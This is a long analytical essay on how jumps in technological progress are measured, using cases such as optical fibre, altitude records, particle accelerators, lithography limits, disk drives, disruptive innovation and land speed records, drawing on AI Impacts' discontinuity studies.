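Knowing which technology won can correct an exaggerated jump in its curve or make it worse. Historians look for the winner's crude forerunners, and each one they find fills in the low part of the curve, so what looked like a jump becomes a more gradual rise. But a writer who knows the winner may also start the story with the first version that mattered and leave out the forerunners.

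### Optical fibre

Optical fibres, which carry messages as light through glass, replaced metal coaxial cables on long-distance lines from about 1980. Such links are usually measured by the number of bits they carry per second multiplied by the distance a signal can travel before it has to be regenerated. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) takes values for 1840 to 2015 from a published chart of all the main technologies. Fibre was 27 years ahead of the trend if earlier progress was exponential, but nothing in the series was more than ten years ahead if progress was doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of the measure itself grew exponentially. AI Impacts thinks the double exponential fits better, so it counts no jump.

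That fit runs to 2015, so it includes about four decades of data on fibre. The rapid growth that fibre brought helps produce the accelerating curve that makes its arrival look ordinary, and nobody in 1975 could have plotted that curve.

The missing points are a better reason to doubt the 27 years. AI Impacts believes the chart omits both the best coaxial cables and the worst early fibres. The most advanced coaxial system, which entered service in 1975, carried 274 million bits a second but needed regeneration about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 million, but over as much as ten kilometres. Multiplying speed by distance gives 274 for the cable and 450 for the fibre, a ratio of 1.6. This measure had been growing about 11% a year, so the increase represents nearly five years of progress. About five years had passed, so the jump is roughly zero. AI Impacts is more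 cautious and says the gap was probably no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress.

Before that, fibre lost too much light to be used for telephone lines. In the 1960s doctors used it in instruments for looking into the stomach, but about 90% of the light was lost within a few metres. By 1970 researchers at the American company Corning had made a fibre that carried about 1% of the light over a kilometre, and in 1979 a Japanese group raised that to about 95%. A telephone engineer who tracked these improvements could have anticipated fibre telephone lines, but one who tracked only working lines would have had no fibre data to plot until fibre was already as good as cable.

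Measured against its own past trend, fibre shows no jump of more than ten years between 1975 and 2000. This is less informative than it sounds, because fibre's performance doubled about every year, so a ten-year jump would have required about a thousandfold improvement. At the coaxial era's growth rate of 11% a year, a threefold improvement would have been enough. A fast-growing technology measured against its own curve therefore needs a very large improvement to jump ahead by a given number of years.

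Transatlantic cable capacity shows no such jump either. It grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for about fifteen years, perhaps because companies had overinvested during the dot-com boom. AI Impacts has warned since 2023 that its telecommunications page contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks the overall conclusion probably still holds.

### Balloons, guns and rockets

Balloons had a well-recorded poor start but still produced an enormous jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) tracks the greatest height above its launch site that any object had reached by human means. The best estimate of the record before balloons is about 2,500 metres, reached by debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280. In 1783 balloons went from 24 metres to 2,700 in three and a half months. The next year one reached 4,000 metres, 1,032 years ahead of the trend.

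Strictly speaking, the curve of record altitudes bent in 1783. But the bend took a few months and the old record had stood for five centuries, so it looks like a jump in yearly figures. AI Impacts points out that with fine enough measurement altitude never jumps, because a rising object passes through every height on the way. A jump in altitude can therefore only be defined over an interval, such as a day or a year.

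The next balloon record, 7,280 metres in 1803, counts as another 1,693 years of progress. The researchers did not search thoroughly for flights between 1784 and 1803, so some of that progress may have come earlier. Even if the progress was spread evenly over the period, each year would have brought about 85 extra years of it.

Both jumps depend on leaving out mountains. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) tracks the greatest height above sea level that any person has reached, including climbers. In 1999 archaeologists found the mummies of three children whom the Incas had sacrificed in about 1500 on the summit of Llullaillaco in the Andes, at 6,739 metres. On this measure the balloon of 1784 set no record, and the balloon of 1803 went only 8% higher than people had been three centuries before. Nobody in 1803 could have used the archaeologists' find to make this comparison.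 AI Impacts doesn't try to estimate the size of the 1803 jump, because nobody knows how Inca mountaineering progressed.

Guns took the altitude record from balloons during the First World War. In 1918 the German Paris gun fired shells to 42,300 metres, 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude records. Grace (2020) lists this among the large, robust jumps. There is little evidence for the guns' own curve, because AI Impacts found only one earlier gun that held the record, a German naval gun of 1914. If guns improved steadily between 1914 and 1918, each of those four years still brought more than fifty years of progress at the earlier rate. Unknown guns from before 1914 could shrink the jump further, though AI Impacts thinks they probably would not remove it.

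In 1942 a V-2 rocket reached 85,000 metres, breaking the Paris gun's altitude record 120 years ahead of the trend. Another V-2 flew twice as high two years later, but that was only 11 years ahead. The first jump looks so much larger partly because the list of altitude records leaves out rockets that flew lower than shells. The same German engineers had been launching smaller rockets since the early 1930s, some of which rose only a few kilometres. On a curve for liquid-fuelled rockets alone, the 1942 flight would be part of a steep climb.

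The altitude record for people also contains a crossover without a jump. Propeller aircraft took the record from balloons in 1923, and balloons took it back in 1927. Both then improved faster, and the record doubled from 11 kilometres in 1923 to 22 in 1935. This is close to the textbook case of a bend, except that the old technology regained the lead.

Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961 reached an altitude of 327 kilometres. Rocket-powered aircraft had held the altitude record since 1951, and his flight was 23 years ahead of their exponential trend. The two latest records belonged to one aircraft, the X-15, which was improving faster than its predecessors. Extrapolating from the X-15 alone would have put Gagarin only 5 years ahead. AI Impacts prefers the longer trend, which is reasonable because the X-15's second record was two weeks old when Gagarin flew.

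However, Gagarin flew in a capsule on top of a converted missile, not in a better rocket plane. Unmanned rockets had passed half his altitude in 1944, and by 1957 one had apparently helped to send centimetre-sized pellets into orbit around the Sun. His flight was therefore 23 years early measured against rocket planes and 5 years early measured against the X-15, but it set no altitude record among objects of all kinds.

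### Around the world

The fastest way to travel around the world changed from ships to aircraft and then to rockets. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* finds four jumps in the travel time and measures the size of each against two trends, one in which the time falls by a steady amount each year and one in which it falls by a steady percentage.

| Year | Change | Jump if the time falls by a steady amount | Jump if it falls by a steady percentage |
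|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | First two expeditions to later ones | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870 | Expeditions to liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931 | Ships to aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961 | Military aircraft to Gagarin | 1 year | 27.5 years |

Gagarin's flight came almost exactly when the first trend predicted, but a trend of that kind soon predicts negative journey times. The percentage trend is the better choice, and Sempere also considers it the more natural fit. He is most confident in the 1931 jump because the data are good only from 1870 to 1961.

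That jump is also the best example of a missing early point. In 1931 Wiley Post and Harold Gatty flew around the world in less than nine days. They broke the record of the airship Graf Zeppelin, which had taken 21 days in 1929, not that of a ship, as the table suggests. American army crews had already flown around the world by aeroplane in 1924, but they took 175 days. This was nearly five times as long as the record at the time, 36 days by ship and train, so lists of records omit it. If the 1924 flight is included, aeroplanes became twenty times quicker in seven years and overtook every other form of transport in that time.

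Sempere argues that the whole record looks roughly exponential because new kinds of vehicle repeatedly overtook older ones, and that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the real gains that ships made in the nineteenth century. That is true of the curve of best times across all vehicles, but the aeroplanes' own times were more predictable, which fits the AI researcher Paul Christiano's claim that people can see in advance when one technology will overtake another.

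### Envelopes drawn long afterwards

The size of a jump can even be measured by later records. Sempere puts the steamship Great Eastern's jump in length at about 40 years, because nobody built a ship longer than its 211 metres until 1899. AI Impacts used the earlier trend to get its figure of 400 years for tonnage. How long a record lasts depends on what later shipbuilders choose to build. A ship too big for its market, as the Great Eastern was, can hold a record for decades because nobody wants another one like it.

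In the 1960s forecasters began to extend envelopes into the future. Robert Ayres, an American physicist who turned to economics, was a prominent advocate of the method. François Hetman describes the procedure in *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a survey written for NATO's aerospace research group. The forecaster plots the life cycle of each technology that has performed some function, draws a curve that touches them all from above, and extends it. The method is attractive because the envelope keeps rising as technologies replace one another, so a forecast can continue past the end of any one technology without the forecaster knowing what the next will be.

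Ayres (2006), in *Turning point*, argues that such curves can be trusted because an economy changes slowly, which makes a continuation of past trends more likely than anything else. By then he no longer expected economic growth to follow its past trend, because he thought several of the forces behind it were running out, including gains in how efficiently machines turn fuel into useful work.

A more basic weakness is that people draw envelope curves for fields in which successors did arrive. A technology that levelled off without a successor makes a poor illustration of the method, so a forecaster who learns from the illustrations will expect successors too confidently. Hetman made a related point, that the literature had been using the same examples for a decade. One chart in his survey, on an axis that ends in 2000, shows the speed of travel rising through trains, aircraft and chemical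 rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft, but no nuclear rocket had flown by that year.

In the 1950s M. Stanley Livingston, an American builder of particle accelerators, plotted the energies of successive machines on a logarithmic scale. The energy of each type levelled off, but the envelope of the curves, which follows the best machine at each date, rose about tenfold every six years. Cyclotrons, for example, levelled off because they push particles with a voltage that alternates at a fixed rate, and particles that approach the speed of light fall out of step with it. Synchrotrons, which adjust the timing, took over.

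The date when Livingston's line bent depends on what the chart measures. The energy of the most powerful proton beam rose fifteenfold, from 33 billion electronvolts (GeV) in 1960 to 500 GeV in 1976. At the old pace, it would have risen more than four hundredfold, so it had fallen well behind by 1976.

Meanwhile, physicists had begun to collide two beams head-on, which makes far more energy available for creating new particles than firing one beam at a stationary target. Later versions of the chart therefore ask how energetic a single beam would have to be to match a collider. For protons the answer is roughly

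$$E_{\text{equivalent}} \approx \frac{W^2}{2m}$$

where $W$ is the total energy of the two beams and $m$ is the proton's rest energy, 0.938 GeV. CERN's first proton collider, which opened in 1971 and reached 62 GeV, becomes a machine of about 2,000 GeV, close to Livingston's line. The American Tevatron, at 1,800 GeV in the late 1980s, becomes one of 1.7 million and is slightly above it.

Growth slowed after the Tevatron. The Large Hadron Collider reached 13,600 GeV in 2022, equivalent to about 100 million GeV for a beam hitting a fixed target. That is less than sixty times the Tevatron's equivalent energy after some 35 years, whereas the earlier pace would have multiplied it several hundred thousand times. A planned American collider of 40,000 GeV would have kept up the earlier pace, but Congress cancelled it in 1993.

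The conversion is physically justified, since the energy of the collision determines which particles can appear, but it also keeps the line straight for about twenty years longer. AI Impacts finds no jump of more than ten years in accelerators, whether it measures the energy of the particles or of their collisions. At Livingston's pace, ten years of progress was nearly a fiftyfold increase, so a single machine could hardly have produced a jump that large.

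The best-known envelope in computing is that of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots how many calculations per second $1,000 bought over the twentieth century. It divides the curve into five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth. By Kurzweil's account, the doubling time for the whole curve shrank gradually from about three years at the start of the century to about one year at the end. He expected a sixth paradigm to continue the curve.

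In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus started from calculation by hand and estimated that performance had since improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. He found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with slow progress before it and very fast progress afterwards.

The two agree about the enormous improvement since the 1940s but differ over the earlier period, where data are sparse. That difference matters for extrapolation. If computing had been accelerating smoothly since 1900, through four changes of paradigm, another change would probably not disrupt the trend. If it took off only in the 1940s, the record contains one sharp upturn and a few decades of fast growth, which is much weaker evidence that a successor will always arrive in time to continue the trend.

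It is harder to accuse Nordhaus of hindsight in his starting point, because people who needed calculations done in 1900 did employ clerks to do them. No one could have divided computing into Kurzweil's five paradigms in advance. In 1935 engineers also relied on analogue machines, which calculated with turning shafts and wheels, and these look like a side branch mainly because digital electronics replaced them. The choice of field matters too. Ayres objected that Kurzweil and others foresaw progress in information technology, health and basic science, but left out food, clothing, housing and transport.

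### Which curve to use

The trend in the best available technology is the right comparison for passengers, armies and anyone else who cares about the result. A traveller in 1931 who wanted to get around the world quickly had no reason to care that aeroplanes had been worse than trains seven years earlier.

Even so, people do not always get the best available technology. Telegraph cables had crossed the Atlantic for nearly a century by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, yet official messages between Washington and Moscow typically took six hours. The Americans needed almost twelve to receive and decode one 3,000-word message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Sempere came across these delays when he considered adding messages to the around-the-world record. Judging by the cables alone, the delay would have seemed to be minutes.

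A single technology's curve is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to keep improving that technology. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) describes progress as running from one breakthrough to the next physical barrier, with research yielding less and less along the way. His best figures come from oil refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, introduced in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Three later processes cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each improved performance by 22% to 35%. A curve of the best available process would show four successful steps, but not that each cost more to develop than the last.

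Barriers of this kind are real. Air resistance, for instance, climbs steeply near the speed of sound, and Ayres notes that Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as slower airliners. But studies of S-curves differ on how regularly technologies level off as they approach such barriers.

People can easily see a barrier where there is none. In the same work, Ayres wrote that the best chess computers were still well below the best human players, their progress had slowed, and nobody was still predicting when they would catch up. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to AI Impacts, the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump of more than ten years' progress.

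## Whether a single technology's curve can be extrapolated

Anyone who measures a jump against one technology's own curve has to decide where that curve was heading. The successor saved people a very long wait if the old technology was about to level off, and a much shorter one if it had decades of improvement left. Since the 1980s, management writers have often assumed that a technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off near a physical limit.

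Richard Foster, a director of the consulting firm McKinsey, popularized the idea in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). According to course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Foster's chapter on the subject is titled "The S-curve: A new forecasting tool" and uses artificial hearts and pocket watches as examples. Foster advised managers to work out a technology's limit from physics, see how near they were to it, and move to a technology with more room to improve before a competitor did. Sailing ships, for instance, can only get so fast because sails can only turn wind into motion so efficiently.

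Foster plotted performance against effort, such as research spending, rather than time. This matters because a curve plotted against time can flatten either when engineers reach a barrier or when their employers stop paying them to improve that technology.

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

$$p(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)}}$$

Here $L$ is the limit, $t_m$ is the date when performance reaches half of it, and $k$ is the early growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is $k(1 - p/L)$, so a technology at a tenth of its limit is still growing at 90% of its original rate. Suppose two technologies start at 1 and grow at 20% a year, but one has a limit of 1,000 and the other a limit of 10,000. After twenty years the first stands at 52 and the second at 54. Ordinary measurement error could hide that difference, although one technology will end up ten times better than the other.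 An analyst can therefore learn very little about the limit from early data and has to get it from somewhere else.

S-curves also make it hard to measure a jump in years of progress. A technology whose performance is limited to 1,000 will never reach 1,001, so anything that does is infinitely many years ahead of it. To get a finite number, the analyst must either extend the old growth rate past a limit the old technology could not have exceeded or switch to the successor's curve.

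### Paradigms and trajectories

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) described engineers in a field as sharing a paradigm, an idea he borrowed from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. A paradigm is a view of which problems matter and which scientific principles and methods will solve them. The engineers' work then follows a trajectory, improving the technology in much the same directions for years. In this theory, a single technology's curve belongs to such a trajectory. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, give the example of aircraft, which followed one trajectory for civilian use and another for military use, each with its own balance of power, weight, speed and range.

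Dosi and Nelson call progress along a trajectory "normal" however big or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for a change of paradigm. A new paradigm need not produce a jump in performance. By their usage, the jet engine was radical even though it barely changed the trend in speed records, and a hundredfold improvement in a chip could be normal.

A new technology can change what people measure. Engineers working with vacuum tubes worried about heat loss, the quality of the vacuum, size and reliability. When transistors arrived, heat loss became less important and small size became very important. An analyst who kept tracking the old priorities would have missed most of what transistors were good for.

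It is also hard to say where one paradigm stops. Dosi and Nelson report that researchers who plotted a trajectory have generally found one, such as from the DC-3 to the Airbus A380, or from crucible steel to the Bessemer and basic oxygen processes. But the aircraft series runs from piston engines to jets, and the steel series covers three different ways of making steel, so another analyst could call either series an envelope. Martinelli, in *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory*, a study of telephone switching, observes that little if any empirical work has been done on changes of paradigm. She argues that finding them requires looking at what engineers know more than at the products they make.

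Dosi and Nelson think that extending a trajectory reduces uncertainty about what is coming but doesn't give anything close to an unbiased estimate of how much time and money it will take. Even so, an analyst who adopts either Foster's account or Dosi's will tend to follow one paradigm until it reaches its limit and then switch to the next. That requires recognizing the limit before the successor has become dominant.

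### The limit of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive resist. They measure progress mainly by the smallest line their machines can print. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, working paper 1994, journal article 1995) examined the industry's repeated predictions that this method was nearly finished. Henderson had gathered costs and sales for every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people.

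The predictions rested on respectable physics. The smallest line a machine can print is

$$R = k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens, and $k_1$ depends on such things as the resist and how well the factory controls the process. In 1977 experts put $k_1$ at about 1 and thought the numerical aperture could not go much above 0.167. They also doubted that anyone could use wavelengths much shorter than 240 nanometres. Together these figures gave a limit of 1.44 microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. Putting later values into the same formula shows how far the limit moved.

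| Assumptions | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | $k_1$ | Smallest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 microns |
| Limit predicted in 1977 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| With larger lenses | 240 nm | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| With the best laboratory processes as well | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The formula was right throughout, but people put the wrong numbers into it. The limit on lens size, for example, came partly from what chipmakers wanted. A larger lens prints finer lines but reduces the depth of focus, the distance by which the wafer can be out of position and still get a sharp image. Depth of focus is about $0.5\lambda/NA^2$, so with $k_1$ at 1 its ratio to the line width is $0.5/NA$. In the early 1980s chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the line width, which rules out any numerical aperture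 above about 0.17. They later learned to manage with a depth of focus equal to the line width, which allowed an aperture of 0.50.

The machines that dominated the industry in 1977 also focused light with mirrors, which made it very hard to exceed a numerical aperture of 0.167. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and in the 1980s Nikon and Canon made those lenses much better than Western specialists had thought possible. The limit that experts took for a law of nature partly reflected one design and what its users were used to.

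Henderson also points out that if X-rays or electron beams had replaced light on schedule, a historian could have described optical lithography as a steady shortening of wavelengths that ended where the formula predicted. The 1977 limit would have looked correct. People know it was too pessimistic only because the technologies competing with optical lithography were late.

Her own curves for the industry, plotted against both time and cumulative effort, looked strikingly like the classic S. In 1994 experts placed the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 microns, which meant that, at the pace of the time, it would be replaced at the leading edge within three or four years. That was also wrong. Resor, writing in a semiconductor trade magazine, recalls a later roadmap in which optical lithography would end after two more generations of chips, and says that roadmap "didn't last long". According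 to SemiWiki, X-ray programmes depended on the assumption that optical lithography would stop at 0.25 microns, but chipmakers eventually used it for the generation they call 14 nanometres.

That name exaggerates how fine the lines were. The best optical machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With $k_1$ at its theoretical floor of 0.25 for a single exposure, the limit is about 36 nanometres. Chipmakers got finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. But even 36 nanometres is forty times finer than the limit of 1977.

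Around 2019 manufacturers began volume production with extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres. Whether this ended optical lithography depends on how the new machines are classified. They project a reduced image of a mask and follow the same formula as earlier optical machines, so they look like the next step in that series. But their wavelength borders on X-rays, and early researchers called the method soft X-ray projection lithography. An analyst who classifies the machines as optical would say that the old paradigm has never reached its limit, while one who classifies them as X-ray machines would say that it was replaced for the finest layers about forty years after experts first predicted its end.

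Electron beams also complicate the idea of a crossover. Pease reports that researchers used them to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and made a 10-nanometre feature three years later. The commercial optical machines of the late 1960s printed lines of 10 to 15 microns, so electron beams were ahead on resolution before the optical machine industry began. They did not displace light in chip production because a beam narrow enough to draw fine lines takes too long to cover a wafer. Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it, but electron beams were a hundred times better on resolution, the only measure the forecasters were tracking.

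### Where disk-drive makers saw the limit

Firms can also disagree about the limit of the same technology at the same time. Clayton Christensen found this in a 1992 study of disk drives. He measured progress by recording density, the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk. One component he studied was the head, which reads and writes the data. The established heads were made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and the newer ones of thin metal films.

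IBM brought thin-film heads to market in 1979. Fujitsu and Hitachi kept improving ferrite heads well into the 1980s and reached several times the density at which IBM had abandoned them. An analyst with data only on IBM's drives would have concluded that ferrite was exhausted by about 1980. Christensen suggested that a firm's forecast that a technology is maturing may itself cause progress to stop, because the firm moves its engineers elsewhere. The firms that switched early gained no clear advantage over those that waited.

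Foster's curve fit better at the level of the whole industry, where components did follow something like an S. But the companion paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), found that new firms' advantage was in new product designs, or architectures, rather than new components. For such designs, a chart of one S-curve crossing another can mislead, because a new design often sells first to different customers, who judge it by a different measure. Small disk drives, for example, stored less than large ones but succeeded first with buyers who cared about size.

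If forecasts of maturity influence spending, the S-shape may partly result from people's decisions. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) develop this idea for start-ups in *Choosing Technology*. They ask why technologies would follow a regular S-curve if entrepreneurs' choices largely shape their development, and look for the answer in those choices. Their argument is theoretical, so it shows how the pattern could arise, not how often it does.

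### Steps and repeated crossings

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who study marketing, tested the S-curve across several industries. In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), they used performance data on 23 technologies, and their article the following year covered 14 technologies in four markets, including computer printers and monitors. They criticized earlier work for often defining technologies by the pattern it was supposed to test. They instead separated technologies by scientific principle, so inkjet and laser printers, for example, counted as different technologies whatever their curves looked like.

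The 14 technologies mostly did not follow a single S-curve. Performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, often more than once. Some new technologies were better than the old ones from the start, and the performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times or not at all.

Some of this irregularity comes from the data. Companies release products one at a time, so a record of the best product on sale rises in steps even if engineers make steady progress. The timing of releases cannot easily explain the longest pauses. In a later summary of their work, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost twenty years, gas discharge improved substantially and took the lead again.

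After a long pause, the size of a jump depends on how the analyst dates the previous value. Say a technology doesn't improve for twenty years and then catches up with its average rate all at once. If the analyst dates the previous value from the last improvement, there is no jump. If there is a reading for every year, the previous value is only a year old and the jump is 19 years.

A pause in a technology's progress also looks the same as maturity while it lasts. Someone who examined gas-discharge lighting fifteen years into its stagnation would have had good reason to call it finished and to use arc discharge as the predecessor for whatever came next. That choice would have proved wrong a few years later, but it would now look perceptive if engineers had lost interest in gas discharge.

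An analyst often learns that a curve was mature only by seeing a successor win, so the date for changing predecessors comes from the outcome. Moving that date can change the measured jump by decades. In the earlier example of a technology that enters the record late, declaring the old technology mature a few years sooner cuts the jump from about 65 years to zero.

Physical limits do sometimes hold. Aerodynamic theory predicted the propeller's limits in the late 1920s, and it was largely right. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft rose by only 13% between 1939 and 2017, when it reached about 531 miles an hour. This is probably the best kind of case for Foster, because the prediction came before the jet. But the later record overstates the theory's success, because after 1945 hardly anyone except racing enthusiasts spent money on making piston aircraft faster.

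Competition can have the opposite effect and revive an old technology. Henderson cites work by James Utterback and Linsu Kim on iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lamps, all of which improved greatly once a new rival appeared. Better gas lighting "nearly bankrupted the fledgling Edison Electric Company". If an analyst includes those late gains in the trend for gas, electric light looks like a smaller jump. But gas might never have improved so much without electric light, so electric light has helped raise the standard it is measured against.

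### Calling a technology disruptive

The theory of disruptive innovation, which Christensen set out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), has a similar problem. A disruptive technology starts out worse than the established one by the standards of mainstream customers, but appeals to a smaller group who want something else, such as a disk drive's small size. It then improves until it is good enough for the mainstream, and established firms that ignored it lose their market.

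In the 2004 critique *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, Danneels asks when a technology becomes disruptive. Digital photography, for example, might have become disruptive when people started buying digital cameras or when film-developing laboratories began to close. If a technology counts as disruptive only after it displaces someone, nobody can use the label to forecast. Danneels also points out that all of Christensen's case studies concern technologies that succeeded. The satellite telephone system Iridium might have disrupted telephone companies, but it failed and so never became a case study.

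Christensen recommended plotting the performance customers want against the performance each technology supplies, and looking for where the lines meet. Danneels agrees that this is straightforward for a historian. A forecaster must first guess which features customers will care about, then extend both lines, often from a few years of data. Danneels lists about twenty features for cars, including range, noise and the risk of theft.

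One of Danneels's examples shows how much the date of a judgement matters. He argued that established firms often cope well with new technology, and noted that Kodak and Fuji had been among the first to embrace digital imaging and then dominated the market for digital cameras. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012 and is now a standard example of a company destroyed by a new technology.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on its own examples in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). For 77 cases from two of Christensen's books, they asked experts on each industry whether four conditions held: established firms had been steadily improving their products, those products had come to exceed what customers needed, the firms were capable of responding, and they failed because of the disruption. Only seven cases, or 9%, clearly met all four. Hindsight could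 have affected the experts' answers too, but they knew the industries well, and the result suggests that many of the original cases had been fitted to the theory because a newcomer won.

Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald defended the theory in *Harvard Business Review* the same year. They said that people misused the word "disruptive" for any successful newcomer, that disruption is a process, and that a disruptive firm can fail. A disruptive firm, they said, starts at the cheap end of a market or among people who previously bought nothing. By this test the taxi service Uber was not disruptive, despite its success, because it began with ordinary taxi customers. This is a good answer to the charge that the label just means "winner", since anyone can check where a firm starts before knowing whether it succeeds.

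Whether the theory helps with prediction is less clear. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth*, an article favourable to the theory, says that a disruptive strategy makes a successful new growth business ten times as likely. That figure is useful only if the researchers classified the businesses without being influenced by how they turned out. Raynor reported a better kind of test in *The Innovator's Manifesto* (2011). After learning the theory, business students became better at picking the survivors among ventures that Intel had funded. But the test did not cover predicting when one technology's performance will overtake another's.

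The iPhone is a harder case for the defenders. In 2007 Christensen said the theory predicted that it would not succeed, because it was a better phone aimed at customers existing phone makers were determined to keep. The 2015 article still classifies the original iPhone as an improvement on other smartphones, but attributes its later growth to disrupting the laptop as people's main way of getting online. That may well be true, but Christensen had compared the iPhone with phones when he predicted its failure, and the comparison with the laptop came only after the iPhone had succeeded.

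Danneels's proposed remedy, which would also apply to S-curves, is to spend decades following every technology that emerges from a scientific development such as genetics or nuclear physics, including the failures. Such a sample would show how often a flattening curve reflected a real limit and how often a promising new technology failed, though researchers would still have to decide which technologies to include.

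## Deciding where a field ends and a new trend begins

Deciding which technologies to include can change the size of a jump by centuries, even when the measure stays the same. The analyst has to decide which technologies compete in the same field and when the field's pace has changed enough to count as a new trend. Land speed records show how much the second decision matters.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* tracks the highest speed anyone has reached in a vehicle on land. If all the records are treated as one linear trend, none is more than ten years ahead of it. When the study splits the same records into several linear trends, it finds jumps of 12 and 13 years for the third and fourth jet-car records, in 1964, and of 25 and 13 years for the last two records on the list.

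The results differ because the expected rate differs. An electric car set the first record in 1898, at about 39 miles an hour, and by 1963 the record was 407, an average gain of 5.7 miles an hour a year. Most of that progress came early, and just before the 1964 records the rate had fallen to 1.8 miles an hour a year. An extra 22 miles an hour is less than four years of progress at the long-run rate and 12 years at the recent one. The jets then raised the record by 164 miles an hour a year through 1965. At that pace, ten years of progress would have added 1,640 miles an hour, more than twice the speed of sound.

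The recent rate is probably the better choice for a simulated prediction, since someone following the sport in 1963 had no reason to expect the pace of the 1920s to return. The long average is still appropriate for a question about the whole century of racing.

Land speed officials also had to decide which vehicles counted. Craig Breedlove's jet car Spirit of America reached 407 miles an hour in 1963, but it broke the international car federation's rules because it had three wheels and its engine did not drive them. For a time there were three rival land speed records. In December 1964 the car and motorcycle federations agreed to recognise the fastest vehicle running on wheels, however it was powered, and no wheel-driven car has held the absolute record since. The officials therefore let jets into the field once they knew that jets were faster. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out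 who is fastest, but an analyst who downloads the current list accepts their decision, perhaps without noticing.

### When a faster trend begins

AI Impacts has a rule of starting a faster trend only at the third data point showing faster progress, so the analyst measures the first two against the old pace.

Suppose a measure recorded every year rises by one unit a year for a century, then by 20 units a year. Suppose also that the expected rate is the average since the trend began. The jumps the analyst finds depend on when they start treating the faster pace as a new trend.

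| When the analyst adopts the faster trend | First fast reading | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one fast reading | 19 years | 0 | 0 |
| After two, as in AI Impacts' rule | 19 years | 16 years | 0 |
| Never | 19 years | 16 years | 14 years |

The pace changed only once here, yet the rule produces two jumps. A count of jumps used as a base rate may therefore include some pairs that each reflect a single change.

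Superconductors are materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. AI Impacts finds that a new ceramic raised their highest working temperature in 1986 by 26 years of progress at the old rate of 0.41 kelvins a year, and that another raised it by 140 years in 1987. Measured against the later rate of 5.7 kelvins a year, the 1987 step would be only about nine years ahead. But nobody could have known the later rate in 1986 from one result, so the rule seems right to keep the old trend for one more data point.

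The rule depends on the number of readings, regardless of the time between them. Drivers broke the land speed record five times in October 1964, so someone applying a rule like this could have identified a new trend within a fortnight. For the tallest church, three readings might take several centuries. Applying the rule also means assuming that a faster pace will continue once it has appeared twice. The jet cars' pace lasted only until 1965, and AI Impacts must have returned to a slower trend afterwards, because no later record could have been 25 years ahead of a trend rising 164 miles an hour a year.

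The rule uses only earlier readings, so someone could have followed it at the time. But in practice, researchers use it alongside what AI Impacts calls "researcher judgments of fit", and they could see the whole graph when they made those judgments. The rule also applies only after someone has decided that the fast and slow points belong in the same series, so it could not have settled in 1963 whether a three-wheeled jet-powered vehicle counted as a car.

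### Buildings, structures and ships

The Singer Building, a New York office tower completed in 1908, was 187 metres high. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts it 383 years ahead of the past trend in building heights. Among structures of all kinds it wasn't a record, because the 300-metre Eiffel Tower had been standing for nineteen years. The size of the jump for later towers also depends on which kinds of structure they are compared with.

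| | Buildings | Freestanding structures | All structures on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer Building, 1908 | 383 years | no record | no record |
| Metropolitan Life Tower, 1909 | 320 years | no record | no record |
| Empire State Building, 1931 | 10 years | 19 years | 19 years |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | 90 years | 32 years | no jump over 10 years |

The last column includes radio masts held up by cables, which were the tallest structures on land from 1954 to 2008. They make the Burj Khalifa look much less exceptional.

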